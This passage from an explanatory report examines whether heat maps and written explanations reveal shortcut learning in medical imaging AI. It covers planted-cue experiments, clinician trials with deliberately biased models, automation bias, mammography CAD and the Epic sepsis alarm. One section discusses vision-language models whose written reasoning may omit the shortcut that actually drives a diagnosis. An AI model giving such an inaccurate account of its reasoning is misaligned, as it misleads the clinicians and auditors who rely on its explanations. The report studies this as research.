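Grad-CAM did best overall, but its average overlap was about a quarter lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower. The largest gap was for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76% lower. Its overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, atelectasis and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material). It performed worst on small findings and complicated shapes, as one would expect from such a coarse grid.

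The result for medical devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, matters most for finding shortcuts. The network detected these devices very well (AUC 0.969), but the brightest point of the map landed on the device in only 36% of films. If a map often misses a tube when the network's job is to find tubes, it could easily miss one that a pneumothorax model uses as a shortcut. However, the network might have recognized devices partly from their surroundings, such as the general look of an intensive-care film, in which case the map was right to highlight something else.

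The same ambiguity affects the whole study. Saporta and colleagues point out that a poor match can mean that the network used the wrong part of the image, that the map misrepresented what the network used, or both. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presents the study as a warning about heat maps, and the study does show that doctors should not rely on them to locate disease. Telling whether the map or the network is at fault requires knowing what the network uses.

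### A hospital tag on the hands of young children

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted faults to test whether explanation methods would reveal them. They used hand X-rays, which doctors use to estimate a child's bone age, along with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In one version of the hand X-rays, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto every image of a child who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they added a striped pattern or blurred the background.

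To check whether a network had learned the planted cue, the researchers added the cue to films that the network had placed in age groups other than pre-puberty. They called a network faulty if this moved more than 85% of those films into the pre-puberty group, and normal if no cue moved more than 10%.

They then compared heat maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity. Values of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The ideal map for a faulty network would highlight only the tag. The table gives the results for the tagged hand films. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of a film, integrated gradients averages along a path from a reference image, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

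| Maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged films, with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged films, with the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal networks, both on untagged films | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The top row is encouraging because the maps highlighted the tag when it was on the film and the network relied on it. But the maps also highlighted the tag to some extent for a normal network, which ignored it. With the dog photographs, the plain gradient map matched the ideal slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). An auditor who saw a bright tag on such a map would have no good reason to suspect one network more than the other.

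The bottom row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at untagged films. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no sign of the fault. The guided backpropagation results support this, since the faulty and normal networks produced very similar maps. The low values for the other methods are harder to interpret because they mean the maps did differ. But an auditor usually has no normal network for comparison, and even with one, a difference between maps of untagged films would not reveal the tag.

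The background blur was even harder to expose, and none of the heat-map methods did so reliably, even on films that contained it. Contrast and noise were similarly hard to expose in the COVID-19 films.

The team also tested TCAV, a method that measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as "hospital tag", affects the network's output. When the researchers tested for the planted faults directly, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, its results did not distinguish the faulty networks from the normal ones. A method that ranked the training films by their influence on a prediction likewise worked only if the user already knew which films to inspect.

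*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a common score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this.

### Asking people to approve or reject the model

A similarity score doesn't measure what a person would conclude from a map, so Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

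| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, the explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, and a hospital committee that felt neutral about a tool might well still buy it. The influential training images lowered the normal model's rating just as much, so they seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell a good model from a bad one.

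The planted cues almost completely determined the answer, which should have made them easier to find than the partial shortcuts in real hospital data. But radiologists know what belongs on a chest film and might notice an odd highlight that these participants missed.

### A cue that radiologists cannot see

An auditor can recognize a tag or a stripe once someone points it out, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, studied a cue that radiologists cannot recognize. They trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White, a task that radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. On chest films from hospitals outside the training data, the AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.98.

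The researchers tested the obvious explanations for how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, disease labels alone reached at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. Networks still scored 0.94 or higher after the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density.

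The researchers then degraded the images. One filter removed the broad shapes and kept only fine texture, until the team's radiologists could not tell that the image was an X-ray, but the networks still performed well. Accuracy fell on very small images but stayed above chance even at 4 by 4 pixels. Heavy blurring lowered the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72.

Saliency maps highlighted no consistent region. When the researchers covered the highlighted areas, the AUC fell but remained at 0.67 or above. In most cases, a network given only one-ninth of the film did almost as well as one given the whole film. When many parts of a film carry the same information, removing any one of them changes little, as with the marker and the shadow, where either cue was enough to produce the full score.

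The finding may not hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, reported that race prediction was less accurate and did not generalize well to another hospital. The experiments suggested that the networks predicted race from other patient characteristics. Gichoya and colleagues also cite an earlier chest X-ray study with an AUC of only 0.66, though it used just 1,296 films.

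Gichoya and colleagues write that diagnostic models appear to use race to produce different health outcomes. Their experiments do not show this, because they trained the networks to predict race, not disease. A diagnostic network could encode race without using it, just as it can harmlessly encode the hospital. They also recommend that developers record patients' race where possible and report a model's accuracy for each group, which is sound advice whether or not the models use race. This check does not require knowing which feature of the film reveals race.

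### Comparing the rankings of three networks

*OSCAR* is meant to locate shortcuts that people cannot see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that detects fluid around the lung and may rely on the patient's sex. The paper compares this network with one trained to recognize sex and with a baseline trained on data in which the fluid is equally common in men and women.

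The method divides every film into regions and averages the heat-map values in each one. It ranks the regions for each film and takes the median rank over all the test films, which gives one ranking per network. If the suspect network's ranking resembles that of the sex network, it may be using sex as a shortcut. But the two could also be alike because both pay attention to the chest rather than the empty corners. A partial correlation allows for this by removing the similarity that each shares with the baseline:

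$$r_{TS \cdot B} = \frac{r_{TS} - r_{TB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}}$$

*T* is the network under test, *S* the sex network and *B* the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *T* correlates 0.6 with *B* and *S* correlates 0.5 with *B*. If *T* and *S* correlated 0.3 with each other, their shared resemblance to *B* would fully explain it, and the formula would give 0. If they correlated 0.7, the formula would give 0.58, which would be suspicious.

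Achara and colleagues tested the method on chest films, brain scans and photographs of faces. They report that its correlations varied with how strongly the shortcut was linked to the label in the training data, and could be used to distinguish a localized shortcut from one spread over the image. Reducing the influence of the suspicious regions also narrowed the accuracy gap between groups.

The method no longer depends on a person recognizing a strange highlight, but someone still has to suspect that the model uses patients' sex and have each patient's sex on record. The auditor must also train the two comparison networks, which a hospital that bought a finished product usually can't do. Matching rankings show only that two networks rely on the same regions, which they may do for different reasons.

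### Adding a disease to a healthy film

An auditor can learn more by changing a feature and seeing how the score changes, as researchers did when they swapped side markers by hand. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that makes such edits. The user supplies a real chest film and types a phrase such as "right upper lobe mass", and an image generator adds the finding while trying to leave the rest of the film unchanged.

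A radiologist and a radiology resident reviewed 800 edited films and judged 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight findings tested, the tool made the requested addition in 89% to 99% of films. The team then took films with no reported findings, made six edited versions of each, and gave them to four existing models.

Adding one disease changed the models' scores for all the others. ElixrB's scores for pneumonia and edema (fluid in the lungs) rose by 58 to 75 percentile points when the researchers added another disease. Ark+ was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 points. Cooke and colleagues suggest that the models had partly learned to recognize sick people in general. Such a shortcut would not involve an identifiable object such as a marker or tube.

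Some of these rises may have been correct, because the tool often added an enlarged heart that nobody had requested, and a model should report one when it is there. This happened in 92% of the films with added edema and 35% to 50% of the films with other findings. The enlarged hearts don't explain why adding edema should raise the score for a hernia, but the editing may also leave traces that a network can detect but people can't see. Running healthy films through the tool without adding any disease would help separate the two effects. The reviewers also saw no unedited films for comparison, which may have made their realism ratings too generous.

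The edited films also helped repair the model. Adding them to the training data raised AUCs by 3% to 19% on held-out films from the NIH and Boston collections and improved results for five of six findings in outside tests. But retraining also made the model tend to underestimate a disease when another was present, because every edited film contained only one added disease.

### From finding a shortcut to removing it

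Other repair methods also start from an explanation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared three of them with two methods that don't use explanations. The task was deliberately hard, with little data and a very strong false cue that was also in the validation set. The explanation-based methods generally did better. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It adds altered images to the training data to break the link between the false cue and the label. Bender had helped develop that method, so a comparison by an unconnected team would be more convincing.

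Four of the five methods require information about which training images contain the false cue. Delzer and Bender tried supplying this information by hand and with SpRAy, a program that groups similar heat maps so that a person can inspect each group. SpRAy worked poorly when the cue was complex or when very few images departed from the usual pattern. In a hospital's archive, those few images might be the ones showing untreated collapsed lungs. Delzer and Bender also found that developers could not reliably tell which version of a repaired model was best when the validation set contained so few exceptions.

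### Treating an explanation as a prediction

Researchers often show a heat map and then add a sentence about what the model does. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) argue that the map is only a measurement, while the sentence is the explanation and should predict the model's output on new images. "The network looks at the lungs" would be hard to test in this way, but researchers can test "The network raises its COVID-19 score when the film has this hospital's marker" by moving the marker.

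Researchers tested an explanation of a model that estimates the risk from bowel cancer using microscope images. According to the explanation, which was based on earlier analyses, healthy-looking glands and immune cells should lower the risk score, and tumor cells spreading into fat should raise it. The researchers slid a small window across the tissue so that each feature gradually came into view. Tumor cells in fat raised the score as predicted, but the glands often raised it too, and the immune cells had no consistent effect. The heatmap method Grad-CAM correctly highlighted the glands, but only the change in the score showed that the explanation had their effect backwards.

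To compare whole explanations, Schirris and colleagues gave each one to GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, along with a description of an image, and asked it to predict the risk model's output. With the detailed explanation, GPT-4o's predictions had an AUC of 0.62 over 132 images. A one-line explanation about tumor and immune cells also scored 0.62, and a nonsense explanation about cows and camels scored 0.55. On the 29 images with the most extreme outputs, the detailed explanation scored 0.79 and the one-line version 0.77. The test could distinguish a plausible explanation from a useless one, but it could not detect small differences in quality between good explanations. Schirris and colleagues acknowledge that some of the errors may come from GPT-4o rather than from the explanations.

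### When the model writes its own explanation

Vision-language models, which take in both images and text, can describe an X-ray and explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences. Such an explanation names the finding, which a heat map can't do. But the explanation is also an output of the model, and it may not describe the calculation that led to the diagnosis.

*The AI Black Box* (2025), a commentary from Massachusetts General Hospital, distinguishes two reasons why a model might write out its reasoning. On a hard problem, it may need the intermediate steps to reach the answer. On an easier one, such as an obvious abnormality on an X-ray, it may write an explanation only because training encouraged it to. The commentary argues that written reasons are less trustworthy in the second case, because the model could reach the same answer without them, but it reports no experiment.

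A basic test is to remove the film or substitute another patient's. If the model still describes "a hazy area in the right lower lung", the description did not come from the film. A model can pass this test and still rely on a shortcut that its explanation leaves out, such as correctly describing a hazy area but basing its diagnosis on the side marker. To detect this, an auditor would have to change only the marker and see whether the diagnosis changed while the written reasons stayed the same.

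MGH also warns that explanations can look clinically appropriate for each patient while the recommendations as a whole vary with insurance status or zip code. Comparing recommendations across groups of similar patients could reveal this, but reading more explanations would not.

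## Whether clinicians notice a faulty model when shown its reasoning

An auditor can compare hundreds of heat maps and edit films to test a suspicion, but a doctor on a ward usually has one patient, one score and perhaps one map. Regulators have hoped that this is enough for the doctor to recognize and ignore bad advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in a randomized experiment with deliberately faulty models.

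### Heat maps from deliberately biased models

The experiment ran online from April 2022 to January 2023 with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The team prepared nine vignettes, or short case descriptions, of patients in the hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was the cause, with a separate answer for each.

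The first two vignettes came without AI and set the baseline. The next six included AI ratings for the diseases, from a reasonably accurate model in three vignettes and from biased models in the other three. The last vignette described advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see a heat map with each AI rating, and the other 231 saw only the ratings.

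One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained a network to predict age and presented it to the clinicians as a pneumonia model, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its map highlighted bones, which lose density with age, rather than the lungs. Another model rated heart failure as likely in overweight patients, and its map highlighted body fat, as Sjoding, one of the researchers, explained in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). The maps therefore correctly showed what the models used. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought the maps made the fault obvious and expected clinicians to notice it.

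Without AI, the clinicians got 73.0% of their answers right (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows how this changed with each kind of advice.

| Advice | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model, no map | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Sound model with map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no map | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

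A clinician who finished the survey gave nine answers after seeing biased advice, so a drop of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake each. The maps recovered 2.3 points, or one answer for every five clinicians. This was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps could have slightly reduced accuracy or undone nearly two-thirds of the harm. Jabbour's comment that they had "seemingly no effect" fairly describes the estimate, but the data don't exclude a useful benefit. A full recovery is unlikely, because even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

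Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have, as one would expect with models that rate a disease as likely in everyone who is old or overweight. The loss could also be hard to see in a hospital's overall results. If a tool with maps gave sound advice on most patients and biased advice on the rest, the gain of 4.4 points would outweigh the loss of 9.1 until the biased advice reached about a third of patients, so the hospital would record an improvement while its oldest patients got worse diagnoses.

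### Why clinicians might follow a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues measured diagnostic accuracy, so their results can't show whether a clinician missed the fault in the model or noticed it and followed the advice anyway.

Some clinicians may not have understood the maps. Someone new to them could think a bright area shows where the disease is, when it shows which part of the film influenced the score. The participants decide on treatment and don't specialize in reading images, and the researchers acknowledged that other clinicians might understand the explanations better. If misunderstanding was the main problem, training should help.

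Other clinicians may have understood the map and found it reasonable, since old age raises the risk of pneumonia and obesity raises the risk of heart failure. They may have seen that the model used age without realizing that it used nothing else. Maps from real products may be even more convincing, because a model can highlight the lung and still misjudge what is there.

An experiment on chest X-rays by Yi, Huang and colleagues suggests that highlighting parts of the image can make an AI's advice more persuasive, whether or not the advice is right. They compared these highlights, called local explanations, with global explanations, which show how the system reaches its diagnoses in general. RSNA, the North American radiology society, reports that physicians given correct advice were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. Those given incorrect advice were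 right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. Physicians also tended to trust the AI sooner when they had a local explanation, even if the advice was wrong.

The remaining possibility is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgment or the evidence should overrule it. Dratsch and colleagues found a large effect in an experiment that did not require anyone to interpret a map. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

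| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These specialists were reading a kind of image they know, so a lack of skill with heat maps cannot be the reason. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it was labeled as AI advice. Part of what looks like trust in machines may be a readiness to accept any confident second opinion, and teaching clinicians to read heat maps would do little to change that.

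### What an online survey leaves out

Nobody's health depended on the answers in Jabbour's survey, and the clinicians could not order another scan or ask a radiologist. In a hospital they could do both, which might protect patients, but they would also have less time and more interruptions, so it isn't clear that the survey exaggerated the harm. The participants were young for the profession, with a median age of 34. Dratsch's results suggest that older clinicians might have been misled less, though still substantially.

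The study tested only heat maps. A sentence such as "this model raises its pneumonia score for patients over 80" would have been much easier to judge than a picture of highlighted bones. The study also did not test whether prior training or a warning would have helped. In the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, the only people who rejected the faulty model had both a warning about false cues and an explanation that named the cue.

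The lack of feedback over time is probably the most serious objection. A clinician has little chance to see a pattern in three biased cases. Someone who used the tool for a year might notice that it suggested pneumonia for every patient over 80, especially if many of them turned out to have something else. But the clinician would have to learn the final diagnoses, and a long run of correct advice on younger patients could build the same kind of trust that Dratsch and colleagues created with their first 10 mammograms.

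### When a heat map seemed to help

The best evidence in favor of explanations comes from a 2026 experiment in *European Radiology* by Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: alone, then with AI ratings, then with AI ratings and Grad-CAM heat maps. Without telling them, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI ratings by one category, enough to make them wrong but still plausible.

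When the radiologists saw an altered rating before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without heat maps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. The rate fell most among the least experienced, from 41.7% to 20.0%. After statistical adjustment, the odds of following a wrong rating were still clearly lower with the maps, by 44%, though the raw counts imply a larger drop.

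There are two reasons to doubt that heat maps would work as well against a model with a real fault. The radiologists always saw the maps in the third round, after reading every mammogram twice, so some of the improvement could come from practice. The more important reason is that the researchers changed the rating after the network had produced it, while the heat map presumably still showed the network's original calculation. A radiologist could therefore catch the error because the map did not match the rating. In a model that has learned a shortcut, the map and the rating come from the same faulty calculation and may agree. Jabbour's models had learned shortcuts, and the maps made little difference in that study.

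Other experiments with heat maps have been less encouraging. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a radiography experiment, participants gave a diagnosis, then saw a heat map and the AI's yes-or-no decision and could change their minds. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 points among students. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when a saliency map was added, but the additional gain from the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

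### When the AI flags nothing

Taib and colleagues tested what radiologists do when AI misses a disease, recording where they looked as they read 60 mammograms. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, sensitivity was 71% for radiologists reading without AI and 39% for those using it (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). The radiologists using AI also paused on slightly fewer points per second (0.44 against 0.47), which the researchers interpret as a less thorough search.

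False alarms did no such harm. In the 14 cases where the AI wrongly flagged something, radiologists using it correctly cleared 39%, against 21% for those without it. The test used one vendor's product, and the radiologists had little experience with AI, so the size of the effect could differ in daily practice. But the untreated collapsed lungs that the drain-dependent network missed would also have reached the radiologist as films with no alarm.

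### Written reasoning instead of a map

Clinicians might find a mistake easier to recognize in written reasoning than on a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases with CT or MRI scans. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

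Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

The study's figures only partly support this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time with the single diagnosis. The reasoning made them no better at rejecting bad advice than almost no explanation did. They did much worse with the ranked list, following a wrong top choice 63% to 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that a list of five makes people less likely to consider diagnoses not on it.

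Some of the benefit of the step-by-step format came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this difference, but not in one limited to cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format. That analysis excluded many of the cases in which the advice could have made a difference. The experiment also tested only scattered mistakes. It did not test a systematic shortcut, which a model can use without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

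### The legal risk of overruling the AI

Even a radiologist who suspects the AI is wrong may hesitate to overrule it. In an experiment published in *Nature Health* on March 10, 2026, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues studied how jurors might judge that decision. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the invented malpractice case that 282 mock jurors read. In the case, an AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. According to AJMC (2026), the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury.

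In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of the jurors said the radiologist who read it once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% who said so of the one who read it twice. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 22-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 11 points.

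The radiologist disagreed with the AI in both versions, so this experiment does not show how disagreement itself affects blame. In earlier work using the same case, the team found that jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the AI than one who had disagreed. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that telling jurors how often the AI makes mistakes softened their judgment of a radiologist who had missed something it found.

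Together these results suggest that radiologists have an incentive to go along with the AI. Baird said, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist may end up in court for rejecting a true alarm, while accepting a false one may send a patient for an unnecessary scan. Agreeing with the AI also offers the radiologist some protection when both miss a disease. If radiologists respond to this incentive, a hospital will see fewer disagreements, which are among the few signs of a faulty model that appear in daily work.

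Mock jurors who read a short written case may not decide as a real jury would after days of testimony. The case also covered only an AI that was right. Reading each scan twice might reassure a jury without doing much to prevent deference. In the Milan experiment, radiologists who made their own assessment first still changed a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases without heat maps. Those who saw the AI's rating first followed its wrong answer at almost the same rate, 36.1%.

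## Two products used for years before their weakness was measured

No one has shown that the faulty X-ray models in the research cases harmed patients, since few if any of them reached a ward. Two other products were used on many patients. American radiologists read millions of mammograms (breast X-rays) with software that marked suspicious spots, and hundreds of hospitals installed an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Both products had been in use for years before independent researchers measured how well they worked.

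### Computer-aided detection for mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) programs mark places on a mammogram that might be cancer, such as specks of calcium or dense patches, so the radiologist can look again. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved CAD for mammograms in 1998, and Medicare, the government insurance program for older people, covered it by 2002. Radiologists used it for 74% of American mammograms in 2008. The yearly cost eventually passed $400 million.

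Tests on selected mammograms could make CAD look useful. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists, working with and without CAD, read the mammograms of 120 women. The set included supposedly clear mammograms from 31 women whose cancer appeared before their next screening. The radiologists recognized the cancer in 42.1% of readings with CAD, compared with 32.2% without it. They also called back healthy women in 23.9% of readings with CAD, compared with 16.9% without it.

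Altogether, CAD added 58 correct callbacks and 118 unnecessary ones, a tradeoff many people would accept to catch cancer. But in ordinary screening, only about 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, so the same changes in callback rates would add roughly 5 correct callbacks and 690 unnecessary ones for every 10,000 women. Even this may overstate CAD's benefit, because radiologists find many ordinary cancers without help.

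### What happened in ordinary clinics

Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of CAD in routine use in April 2007. An accompanying editorial called it the most comprehensive to date, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*. The study covered 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women, taken at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Of these women, 2,351 received a breast cancer diagnosis within a year of screening. Seven facilities started using CAD during the study, so the researchers could compare those facilities' results before and after the change.

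A 2011 follow-up covered 1.6 million mammograms from 90 facilities, 25 of which had used CAD for an average of 27.5 months. The journal digest NEJM Clinician gives the main figures for the 2007 study and summarizes the follow-up.

| | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 study: healthy women correctly cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| 2007 study: positive predictive value | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| 2011 study: healthy women correctly cleared | 91.9% | 91.4% |
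| 2011 study: all women called back | 8.4% | 8.9% |

In the 2007 study, radiologists using CAD wrongly called back 128 of every 1,000 healthy women, compared with 98 without it. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that the biopsy rate rose by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate stayed the same. Sensitivity rose, but the increase was not statistically significant, according to Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*.

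Seven facilities are a small sample, and their radiologists were new to the program, so they may not yet have learned which marks to ignore. The larger follow-up gives some support to this objection and weakens the evidence of harm, because it found a much smaller increase in false alarms. But it found no improvement in sensitivity either, so it provided no evidence that the program helped.

Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) repeated the comparison with digital mammograms, which had replaced film, in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. The ASCO Post, a cancer newspaper, reports a sample of 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009. The 271 radiologists worked at 66 facilities. Sensitivity, specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) and the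 detection of invasive cancer did not differ between readings with and without CAD. Radiologists using CAD found more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts, but some of these growths would never have become dangerous.

Some of the radiologists read mammograms both with and without CAD, which allowed a comparison within the same people. Their odds of catching a cancer were 47% lower with CAD. For a radiologist who caught 85% of cancers without the program, this would mean catching about 75% with it. The confidence interval is wide, and in this example would run from 62% to just under 85%.

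Radiologists may search less carefully where the program has marked nothing, as they seemed to in the experiment by Taib and colleagues when AI missed a cancer. But the women were not randomly assigned to CAD, and the radiologists may have used it at clinics with different patients or equipment, so the finding of harm is less secure than the finding of no benefit.

### Why visible marks did not reveal the problem

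A radiologist could judge each CAD mark by inspecting the tissue under it, but could not tell from this whether the program helped. In the test with 120 women, the program made an average of 2.8 marks per woman. At that rate, screening 1,000 women would produce about 2,800 marks, although only about five of the women would have cancer. A radiologist could correctly dismiss nearly all of these marks and still call back 30 more healthy women than before, without knowing that the program had caused the increase.

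Changes in the number of missed cancers would have been even harder to notice. The facilities in the 2007 study averaged about 11 women with cancer a year. If CAD raised or lowered a facility's sensitivity by 5 percentage points, the facility would miss about one fewer or one more cancer every two years. Someone would also have to match the mammograms with later diagnoses to detect the change.

The 2007 study came nine years after FDA approval and about five years after Medicare coverage. The delay arose mainly because nobody had completed a large study of results in routine use. Such a study required only a record of which mammograms had been read with CAD and which women had cancer, so neither the software's complexity nor its secrecy prevented one. An explanation of each mark might have helped radiologists dismiss the false ones, but it could not have shown whether women were better off.

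Randomized trials were feasible. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports one with 31,057 women. The trial compared one radiologist using CAD with two radiologists reading the same mammogram, so it did not test whether a clinic with one reader would do better by adding CAD.

Radiologists still used CAD for about three-quarters of American mammograms the year after Fenton's study appeared. Lehman described CAD as "a story of getting ahead of ourselves" in AuntMinnie's *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD*.

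### The Epic sepsis alarm

Epic Systems makes patient-record software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. In 2018 it released an alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model, which repeatedly calculates a score from 0 to 100 from the patient's record. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model with data on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. By 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals used it.

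Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) ran what they described as the first independent test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The hospital's alarm went off at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended. The counts below are calculated from their reported figures.

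| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alarm missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it went off for 18% of all patients. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Many of the 843 correctly flagged patients were already receiving treatment, and only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. The alarm therefore flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have sped up.

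The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In Singh's view, the model had therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognize, and when. The target was again badly chosen, because a hospital wants an alarm for cases its clinicians have not yet recognized.

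### Scores that rose after doctors had acted

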